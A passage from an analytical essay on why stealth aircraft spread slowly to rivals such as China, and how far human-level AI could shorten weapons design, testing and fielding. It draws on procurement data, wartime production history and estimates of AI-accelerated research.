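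No single defector could have given China the knowledge to build a stealth aircraft, because each engineer knew only a small part of the aircraft and its suppliers. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

Even the original makers can lose knowledge of this kind. The United States stopped producing F-22s in 2011, and in 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion. When the government tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it found few records of the process, and most of the staff who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

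The Gillis contrast stealth with the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany needed only three to five years to build comparable ships, even though Admiral Tirpitz, the head of its navy, had obstructed research on the turbines that drove them. German industry already had most of the necessary skills, and the steelmaker Krupp could apply what it knew to armour and guns. Civilian industry offered China much less help with stealth, since nobody builds commercial aircraft to the tolerances it requires or coats them to absorb radar.

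### Cost, organisation and China's progress

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations differently. Under his adoption-capacity theory, which he summarises in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an innovation's spread depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The cost depends on the unit price and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

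Aircraft carriers show how organisational obstacles can slow adoption. Britain invented them in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first wanted aircraft only to help aim its guns. The United States and Japan used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook Britain.

By Horowitz's criteria, stealth should spread slowly because it is expensive and has no civilian market. Adopting it requires little change to an air force's culture, since pilots still fly the aircraft on familiar missions. Rich states that want stealth should therefore get it, while poorer ones go without.

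China is a good test of the two theories because it had both money and willingness. Its military spending was $228 billion in 2017, and the J-20 threatened nobody's career. From 2010 to 2015 it spent about $22 billion developing its own jet engines for combat aircraft, yet in 2018 its engineers reportedly could not explain why the engine intended for the J-20 kept failing. The J-20 entered service with weaker engines and reported faults in its flight-control software. Money and willingness had not been enough, which supports the Gillis' theory. Japan's F-2 fighter supports it too. Japan was a leader in high technology and had American help, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

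Horowitz's theory is better at explaining why so few countries tried to build stealth aircraft. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* notes that only a handful of countries have ever produced jet fighters with their own resources and technology. Several American allies that might have been able to build a stealth aircraft bought the F-35 instead. Counting their decisions as evidence that stealth is hard to copy would overstate the difficulty.

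Robert Farley, another political scientist, raised a similar objection in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He argued that export controls and intellectual-property law keep Chinese firms from acquiring technology they might otherwise be able to use, which would make slow diffusion partly the result of policy. He added that countries also obtain weapons through trade, and that China was ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied that second place may be worth little, because a slightly less stealthy fighter is detected at a greater range and may lose every engagement.

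China's progress since 2019 weakens the Gillis' case somewhat. It has mass-produced the J-20, fitted it with Chinese engines and unveiled another stealth fighter, the J-35. By 2025 outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at around 300, compared with fewer than 200 F-22s ever built. Several of the faults the Gillis listed in the J-20 were problems of a new aircraft. The F-117 also had serious limitations when it entered service, and the Gillis accept that the J-20 may already match or surpass the F-117 by some measures. But they argued only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and their main finding about the first twenty years stands.

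Aircraft counts may still overstate what China has achieved. Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China’s peer stealth threat*, objects to comparisons that simply count J-20s against American fighters. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a similar US Air Force analysis, which argued that China attributes American success to the technology itself and overlooks how the Air Force combines stealth aircraft with its other aircraft. The Air Force has some interest in believing this, but it fits Horowitz's point about organisation, since a rival can own the aircraft for years before it learns to use them equally well.

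### What the lead bought

Before stealth, destroying one well-defended target could take dozens of aircraft, most of them to jam radars, attack missile sites or fend off fighters. On 17 January 1991, F-117s flew over Baghdad in the opening attack of the Gulf War, and the Iraqi air-defence system failed to detect them. A single stealth aircraft could now strike several targets. The United States lost no F-117s in that war and only one over Serbia eight years later.

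Stealth was only part of the reason for the victory in 1991. The United States also had guided bombs, satellite navigation and a large army in the desert, and Iraq was a much weaker opponent. The American lead did not extend to everything. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel throughout the war, and American Patriot batteries stopped almost none of them.

In the 1980s, according to Westwick, some American analysts argued that stealth and precise conventional weapons could take over many of the tasks of nuclear weapons. A small bomb that lands on its target can destroy it as well as a large one that lands nearby. The idea did not get far because the armed forces and their plans were too committed to nuclear deterrence. A case study by the Air Force Center for Systems Engineering describes the B-2 as designed in this period to carry nuclear weapons through Soviet defences and only later adapted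 to precision strikes.

The United States was the only country with stealth aircraft for over three decades, and for much of that time it also had by far the strongest conventional forces. It still could not dictate terms to Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons. A B-2 might have reached a missile silo undetected, but destroying every silo, mobile launcher and submarine before any of them could fire would have been far harder. The exclusive period was very long, but the advantage was not decisive. The United States mainly gained the ability to attack weaker states at little risk to its own pilots.

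Even this advantage has limits. In its 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026, the United States dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran, which has nothing comparable, launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Iran's government was still in power when the fighting stopped.

### Counter-stealth radar

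Rivals can also reduce the value of stealth without building stealth aircraft, but the fourth-power rule makes this difficult to do by increasing radar power alone. Doubling a radar's range against a stealth aircraft takes 16 times the sensitivity, and undoing a tenfold loss of range takes 10,000 times.

An easier approach is to exploit the conditions in which stealth works poorly. Shaping an aircraft to deflect radar works best when the wavelength is much shorter than the parts of the aircraft it strikes. Waves a metre or more long are close to the size of a tail fin or wingtip, which then returns a stronger echo whatever its angle, and thin coatings absorb little of them. But long-wave radars measure position imprecisely, so they can warn of an approaching aircraft but can't guide a missile to it. Another approach is to place receivers far from the transmitter to catch the waves that the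 aircraft reflects away. Heat sensors can also detect aircraft without using radar.

By most accounts, the Serbian battery that shot down the F-117 in 1999 relied on tactics as much as equipment. It found the aircraft with an old Soviet long-wave radar and switched on its more precise targeting radar only briefly, giving American aircraft little chance to locate and attack it. The F-117s had also been flying predictable routes. The loss shows that a small country with outdated equipment could occasionally defeat stealth, but not that it could do so routinely.

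Computers have since helped the defenders as well. Better signal processing can pick a fainter radar echo out of the noise, and the Gillis acknowledge in an essay for War on the Rocks that it has eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. They conclude that newer aircraft need to be made even more precisely, which makes them even harder to imitate. Better detection also reduces the need to imitate them, because a state that can detect stealth bombers well enough to protect its own territory may not mind having none.

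The performance of current radars against stealth aircraft is largely secret. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section once ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre. Because detection range scales with the fourth root of cross-section, the same radar would detect the aircraft 47 times farther away if the high estimate were right than if the low one were. Confident public claims that a particular air-defence system can or cannot defeat stealth therefore deserve little trust.

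### Which delays could human-level AI remove?

AI could most obviously help with design. In 1974, calculating an aircraft's radar echo was a serious obstacle, but ordinary computers had made it much easier by the time China began work on the J-20. Human-level AI would be more useful for the problems that remained, such as reconciling the demands of radar, aerodynamics and engines, or writing and checking millions of lines of flight software. Thousands of copies of such an AI could also share what they learned more completely than 6,000 engineers can.

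The Gillis doubted in 2019 that AI would change much, arguing that computers could not conceive a design and that machine learning could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. That was a reasonable view of the systems of the time, but it does not apply to human-level AI, which by definition can do the work of a skilled engineer, including the parts that call for judgement.

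The argument about physical testing is stronger. Computer analysis failed to predict a problem with the F/A-18 fighter and helped little in solving it, so the manufacturer needed extensive ground and flight tests. A more capable AI would have chosen better tests and learned more from each one, but it would still have had to wait for the aircraft to fly, because nobody had the necessary data until then.

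AI could remove some of the protection that tacit knowledge gives the leader. If an AI system monitors a production line and learns from thousands of attempts how an absorbent coating behaves in damp weather, that skill is stored in a file. The leader can copy the file to a new factory in an afternoon, but a spy who steals it gets much of what an experienced workforce knows. Carter's remark about what cannot be stolen would be less true. The thief would still need similar machines and materials, since a skill learned on one production line may not transfer to another.

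The remaining delays are physical. Factories need precise machine tools, and someone has to build those first. A new alloy or coating has to withstand heat, vibration and weather for a realistic length of time. At one point, Chinese engines for the J-11, a copy of a Russian fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Russian original. Engineers can confirm that they have fixed such an engine only by running it for hundreds of hours, and running twenty at once helps only a state that can build that many.

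The dates give a rough idea of how much time AI might save. China took about twelve years to go from starting work on a stealth fighter to testing the J-20 in 2010, and another seven to put it into service. If AI had cut the twelve years to two and left the seven unchanged, China would have needed nine years instead of nineteen. With the same late start, the J-20 would have entered service about 24 years after the F-117. If China had started as soon as the F-117 entered service, the gap would have been nine years. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that starting early could matter more than designing quickly.

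The American programme suggests that the later stages can also go faster than they did in China. Lockheed flew Have Blue 20 months after receiving the contract, and took 31 months from a further contract to fly the F-117, using human designers and 1970s computers. Westwick attributes some of this speed to secrecy, which kept auditors and procurement officers away. The programme also drew on two decades of earlier research and a workforce that already knew how to build unusual aircraft. AI might replace much of the research, but a state without the workforce and factories would still have to create them.

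### Drones and AI spread faster

In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that the long American lead in stealth is no guide to present-day military technology. He thinks the United States has no lasting lead in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Drones can be copied without the radar ranges and secret coatings that stealth requires. Small military drones use parts developed for hobbyists, and one Chinese company, DJI, dominates that market. Iran designed cheap attack drones and supplied thousands to Russia, which then built tens of thousands more from the Iranian designs.

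He thinks AI software spreads even more easily because it comes from commercial companies with customers around the world. He expects that within a few months China's armed forces will have models equal to those the United States used against Iran. It will then matter which military learns to use them first, much as it did with aircraft carriers. He also cites Stephen Biddle's research on land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that opponents were on average less than three years apart in military technology, so stealth was an exception by that standard.

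Leading in the underlying technology does not guarantee a lead in the weapon. Scharre reports that Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The United States has better AI companies and an economy 140 times as large, but for decades its defence industry has built small numbers of very expensive weapons. In the first section's formula, this is the case where the rival converts faster and the exclusive period is negative.

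Scharre's contrast is convincing for cheap drones but less so for everything else AI might help design. The Gillis expect autonomous aircraft to become about as complex as crewed ones, so the most capable drones would be as hard to copy as fighters. Horowitz leaves open how military AI will spread. He expects it to reach many countries quickly if it stays close to commercial products, but its most important military uses may have no civilian equivalent, and those would be harder to imitate. Even if every major power had the AI to design a stealth bomber, building one would still require the factories and test flights that delayed the J-20.

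## How much could human-level AI speed up weapons research?

AI would have to make the research six times as fast to cut the J-20's twelve years of design to two. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably speed up technology as a whole by more than that, bringing a century of progress in less than ten years. In their example, the century after 1925 is compressed into one decade, and the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission instead of six and a half years.

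A tenfold acceleration would cut a ten-year design effort to one year, and fielding time would then make up most of the conversion lag. But an average for all technology may be a poor guide to any one weapon, because AI can speed up thinking much more than testing.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with the total amount of research-related thinking that people and AI systems do. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power available to run AI models, about 2.5-fold, by the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability, about tenfold. For example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and by early 2025 a better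 model cost about $0.04.

The paper forecasts that AI research effort will match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. How much it increases after that depends on how long the growth continues. In the paper's conservative case, a lack of electrical power keeps companies from enlarging their training runs any further, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, computing power for running models still doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

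Progress would not rise in proportion to effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns with a standard formula from the economics of growth:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. It sets β at 2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. With these values, 4 per cent more researchers each year gives steady technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.

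To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year because new ideas become harder to find, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years (21.5 × 1.4^10). If effort rises gradually, without the initial jump, it has to roughly double every year. The conservative case provides far more research effort than this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring over three hundred years of progress in a decade.

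The calculation extrapolates far beyond its data. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the values of λ and β from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors on a period when research effort rose about 20-fold, and apply them to a ten-million-fold rise. The calculation also assumes that research requires only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it also requires experiments and equipment, and allow for this by raising the required increase in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. In the conservative case, the increase in effort is still a thousand times larger than required, but the size of the allowance is an assumption.

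They are less confident in a footnote, where they replace the formula with one in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. This represents a world where AI quickly finishes all the tasks that can be done in parallel, and the rest have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. If the effort builds up evenly, progress averages about seven times its original speed, which gives seventy years of progress in ten. That version leaves out the rising difficulty of new ideas, and they concede that with it "the case no longer seems clear".

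### Evidence from AI companies

AI companies are a natural place to look for early signs of faster research, because their work is mostly software and their staff have the best models. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was.

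Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The figures are self-reported, with Claude judging its own role, and they measure how much Claude takes part in the work, not how much time it saves.

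Evidence on speed has often come from asking staff. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of one such survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI affects their productivity. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

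Models do not necessarily improve faster when researchers become more productive. In September Anthropic said that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But on 5 November METR, an outside group that had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to calculate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

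This is better evidence than a staff survey, but it has serious limits. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

AI that speeds up AI research could start a self-reinforcing acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the effect would need to be. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In past data, algorithms had to become about 15 per cent more efficient to add one point to the index, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency grew at about the same rate. For progress to keep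 accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point therefore has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the productivity gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent.

On that estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the effect has been growing. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's surveys. The result is compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, since they gave a self-sustaining loop roughly even odds and their conservative case does not assume one.

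A more serious difficulty for weapons research is that AI may improve quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as optimising algorithms, writing code and doing many parts of mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, but testing whether an alloy cracks after a thousand hours of heat takes a thousand hours unless researchers find a reliable shortcut.

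Scientists' use of AI already differs in this way. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September. Computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians used Claude disproportionately often, while physical scientists who work in laboratories used it relatively little. Collecting data takes up 28.6 per cent of researchers' working time but accounted for only 11.5 per cent of the sessions. These are one company's figures about its own users, and they don't measure how much scientists discover with AI.

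### Speeding up one part of a programme

For a single weapon, a simple formula is more useful than a model of the whole economy. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a programme's time and that AI makes the thinking s times as fast. The programme as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The term 1 − p is the share of the time that AI leaves unchanged, and it limits the total speedup no matter how fast the thinking becomes.

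Human researchers on a ten-year programme might spend 60 per cent of the time (six years) thinking and the remaining four years on experiments and other physical work. AI that thinks 100 times as fast would reduce the six years to about three weeks but leave the four years unchanged, so the programme would last 4.1 years. If thinking took up 90 per cent of the original ten years, only one year of physical work would remain and the programme would last 1.1 years. The table gives the length of the same programme, in years, for a wider range of assumptions.

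| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Except in the bottom row, most of the gain comes from making the thinking the first ten times faster. A programme that is 60 per cent thinking would save only three more weeks if the thinking were instantaneous rather than 100 times as fast. The amount of physical work in such a programme therefore matters more than how far AI will surpass human researchers.

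Anthropic has already run into the same limit. Human code review became the bottleneck when Claude took over most of the coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which the company's agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten those sessions by only a fifth. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is compatible with METR's overall figure of 1.9 if AI has accelerated only about half of the work. Human-level AI could review the code and give the instructions itself, so these delays would shrink.

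Data collection is harder to hand over to AI. If it takes 28.6 per cent of a researcher's time, research would go only 3.5 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

The share p in the formula has to refer to calendar time, not working hours. Engineers often analyse one test while technicians prepare the next, and speeding up analysis that overlaps with other work does not make the programme finish sooner. So p could be well below 90 per cent even if staff spend 90 per cent of their hours at a desk.

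AI could also reduce the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on choosing the best ones and analysing the results. If better planning halved the four years of physical work in the first example, the programme would last 2.1 years. If it removed three quarters of that work, the programme would last 1.1 years, the same as if thinking had made up 90 per cent of the original time. The dispute about short design times is therefore largely about how many experiments good thinking can make unnecessary.

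### Limits that faster thinking does not remove

MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the objection about experiments by arguing that overall progress is an average. The world could have a century of progress in a decade, even without any advance in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. This may be true of the economy, but a weapons programme needs progress in particular fields. A hypersonic missile, for example, needs materials that withstand extreme heat, and advances in mathematics cannot make up for the lack of them.

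Endurance tests for jet engines take a fixed amount of time. Running an engine for 400 hours takes almost 17 days. If engineers have to change the design ten times, the tests alone take five and a half months, even if AI produces each new design in an afternoon. Making the new parts takes longer still. Testing several versions at once saves time, but not when each design depends on what went wrong with the previous one.

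AI can propose new materials far faster than anyone can make them, though robots can speed up the making. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory guided by AI had produced about forty new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who examined the results argued that most of the compounds were already known or had been misidentified. Before using a new material in a weapon, engineers also have to know how it behaves as a large part, after welding, under vibration and after years in storage. They can speed up ageing by heating samples, but heat may cause faults that would never appear in normal storage and fail to cause others that would.

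Test ranges are scarce, and smarter researchers would still have to wait their turn to use them. Many wind tunnels that reproduce hypersonic flight can do so for only a fraction of a second, so developers still depend on flight tests, each of which uses up a vehicle. Official schedules cause delays too. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. American regulators held the key meeting on its authorisation almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because they had to give fifteen days' public notice. Safety reviews of missile tests could cause similar delays, although a government in a hurry can change its own rules.

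Computing power is also limited. The estimated 25-fold annual growth covers AI research effort everywhere, and a weapons laboratory would get only part of it. Detailed simulations of airflow or explosions may compete with the AI for the same chips. Even AI research, which needs no test ranges or furnaces, depends heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experimental work.

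The most useful data for weapons design are secret. Companies train their models mainly on public or purchased text, which contains little about how warheads age or why a submarine propeller makes noise. A government could give a model its test records, but it would have to run the model on isolated networks and trust the model with some of its most sensitive secrets. Older records may also be incomplete, as the United States found when it tried to remake Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads.

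### Which weapons could AI design fastest?

Human-level AI could speed up software the most, because a developer can test a cyber tool on a copy of the target system in minutes. Developers can also test programs that steer existing drones or pick out a stealth aircraft's faint echo from recorded radar signals in minutes, although they need realistic recordings and will eventually want a field test. For weapons like these, thinking may make up more than 90 per cent of the work. Small drones come next, since a team can build many cheap prototypes, fly them at the same time and crash them without much loss.

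Jet engines, submarines and hypersonic missiles are near the slow end of the range. Like stealth aircraft, they are complex, their prototypes are expensive and realistic tests take a long time to arrange. The 60 per cent in the example is an assumption, and it may be too high for some of these programmes. Lockheed spent part of the 20 months it needed for its first stealth prototype building the aircraft, and AI designers would still have had to wait for that.

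Some weapons are quick to design but slow to test. In 2021 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, changed a drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists made none of them. The exercise is one of the few public demonstrations of AI in weapons design. It shows that the computational work can take only hours, but not how many of the predictions were right or whether anyone could have produced, stored or used the molecules.

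How far simulation can replace tests depends on how well scientists understand the physics. In 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos were confident enough in the uranium bomb that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. The plutonium bomb relied on a precisely timed inward explosion that they trusted less, so they first tested one in New Mexico. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It assesses its warheads with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and with supercomputer simulations, which it can check against records of more than a thousand earlier tests.

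That success involved weapons the country had already tested, or modest changes to them. A simulation is most reliable near the conditions in which it has been checked against reality, and a transformative weapon would probably lie further from them. The same is true of simulations that learn from data. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures that would have taken laboratories an enormous amount of work to determine. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no comparable public collection exists for turbine blades or radar-absorbent coatings.

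Human-level AI could find better approximations, recognise when a simulation is likely to be wrong, and extract more from old test data than the people who collected them did. MacAskill and Moorhouse name biochemistry, materials science and robotics among the fields where simulation could often replace experiments. For weapons in those fields, AI might cut the physical work by half or more. It is much less likely to eliminate the final tests, because militaries will hesitate to rely on a weapon they have never seen work.

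### Unequal access to test data

Even with equally good AI, the leader and its rival may need different amounts of physical work. A state with extensive test records and accurate simulations can skip experiments that a newcomer has to carry out. The United States has data from over a thousand nuclear tests, while China carried out about 45 before it stopped in 1996. This difference matters less when human researchers on both sides also need many years for calculation and design. Once AI has removed most of those years, the state with fewer records still has to do the extra experiments.

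Suppose that both sides would need ten years to design a weapon with human researchers, that their AI thinks 100 times as fast, and that the leader gets its AI six months earlier. If thinking makes up 90 per cent of the leader's programme but 60 per cent of the rival's, the leader finishes its design in 1.1 years and the rival finishes 4.1 years after getting its own AI. If both sides then take equally long to field the weapon, and copying the leader's weapon would take the rival longer than designing its own, only the leader has the weapon for about three and a half years, compared with six months without the acceleration. If the rival has the better test data instead, and the percentages are swapped, its weapon enters service two and a half years before the leader's.

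## How long would new weapons take to build and field?

A weapon that AI designs in a year has no military use until someone has tested it, built it in quantity and trained people to operate it. These steps can take much longer than the design, as they did for the American Liberty aircraft engine. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it had fewer than 300 aircraft, and according to Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), none of them could carry bombs or machine guns on a combat mission. Later that year, two engineers designed the Liberty in less than a week, and a prototype was running about a month later. Congress voted $640 million for a programme that included 22,500 of the engines. American-built aircraft with Liberty engines did not go into combat until August 1918, three months before the war ended, and most American pilots in France flew French or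 British aircraft.

### From a prototype to useful numbers

Engineers first check that a new weapon meets its specification, and then ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots test it in realistic conditions, which often reveals faults that need a redesign. The manufacturer has to set up a production line, make special tools and find suppliers for every part. The armed forces have to train crews and mechanics, stock spare parts, decide who will command the weapon, and develop a doctrine for how to fight with it. Many of these steps can overlap, but a state that builds hundreds of aircraft before it has finished testing may have to modify them all.

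The F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006. The US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, by which time Lockheed had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft.

Even a familiar weapon can be slow to produce in large numbers. In early 2022, the United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army set out to reach 100,000 a month, but three years and several billion dollars later it was making only about 40,000. The shells needed no new design, but the Army had to build or enlarge plants for the metal bodies and the explosives, and the country had made no TNT since the 1980s.

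### Eleven years in peacetime

The best recent figures on American weapons come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 of the Pentagon's largest programmes. Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. They took 132 months on average, or 11 years, from the start of the programme. Another 17 had not yet reached that point and were expected to take 149 months.

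Both averages are probably too low. They leave out six programmes that still have no new date, mostly because of long delays. Eight others recently postponed tests or production decisions without officially changing their expected in-service dates. The average for completed programmes also excludes cancelled ones. In 2025 the Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, a light tank, after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two.

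These 11 years already include most of the design time discussed in the previous section, because a programme starts before most of the engineering is done. Adding the two figures would count that time twice. The 11 years include only the first part of the fielding time, because they end when a few units have the new weapon, which is rarely enough to be useful.

The Pentagon also has a faster route, which is supposed to take no more than five years. The F-15EX, an updated 1970s fighter, reached full-rate production within that time, which GAO credits to its use of proven technology. But 18 of the 40 programmes that took the faster route between 2018 and 2025 began with technology that was not ready, and many of them struggled to deliver anything that units could use. The Army's programme for a new infantry vehicle took seven years to identify its critical technologies.

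Much of the delay in American procurement therefore comes from unfinished research and from requirements that officials set years in advance. Human-level AI could help with both. If it brought an entirely new weapon to the stage at which the F-15EX program began, the remaining work might take about five years at the Pentagon's best peacetime pace. That would still be five times as long as design takes in the most optimistic examples.

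### How much faster is wartime?

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average. Ding and Dafoe report that the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft over the whole war, more than Britain and Germany combined. Shipbuilders also learned to work faster. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

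Little of this came from overall economic growth. The country's use of fuel and electricity rose by only 46 per cent between 1939 and 1944. Aircraft production grew so much faster because the government stopped civilian car production and moved workers, machines and metal into the war effort.

New plants still took years to reach full output. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941, when the B-24 bomber it would build was already flying. The plant had completed only 56 aircraft by the end of 1942 and didn't reach its goal of one an hour until 1944.

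A new and complicated aircraft took longer. In early 1940, the US Army asked manufacturers for what became the B-29 bomber. The B-29 first flew in September 1942 and went on its first raid 21 months later, in June 1944. The F-35 took eight and a half years to get from first flight to its first combat-ready squadron. The Army had ordered well over a thousand B-29s before the first one flew, and it sent them into combat with engines that were still prone to catching fire. Some of the difference is due to the F-35's complexity, but much of it is due to the risks a government will take in a major war.

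Small drones in Ukraine have a much shorter development cycle. Pilots steer most of them by radio. When Russian forces jam the frequencies in use, Ukrainian workshops change the radios or the software, and the new version can reach the front within days or weeks. Soldiers and manufacturers commonly say an improvement gives them an advantage for a few weeks or months before the other side adapts.

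Ukrainian officials put production at a few thousand drones in 2022 and about two million in 2024, and Scharre's more recent figure is four million a year. Ukraine could increase production this quickly because it needed little new industry. Small workshops assemble the drones from motors, batteries and cameras, many of which come from China.

Even in the war in Ukraine, larger changes have taken longer. In 2024 Russian forces started using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Ukraine did not have similar drones in large numbers until 2025. Ukraine also took more than two years of full-scale war to create a separate branch of its armed forces for drones.

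### The case for decades of delay

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect the largest military effects of AI to take decades. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers most of its benefits only after other technologies change. They compare it to electricity. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not see the full gain in productivity until the 1920s. In older factories, a central steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first had to give each machine its own electric motor and then rearrange the factory.

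Armed forces took as long to adopt new technologies. The US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared it would reduce their authority on board. Radar became important only in the Second World War, half a century after Heinrich Hertz showed that objects reflect radio waves. Few people foresaw which uses would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays, while Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

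If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Because those forty years start in the early 2010s, the lag after human-level AI could be shorter. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, armed forces would already have had almost thirty years to adapt to weaker systems.

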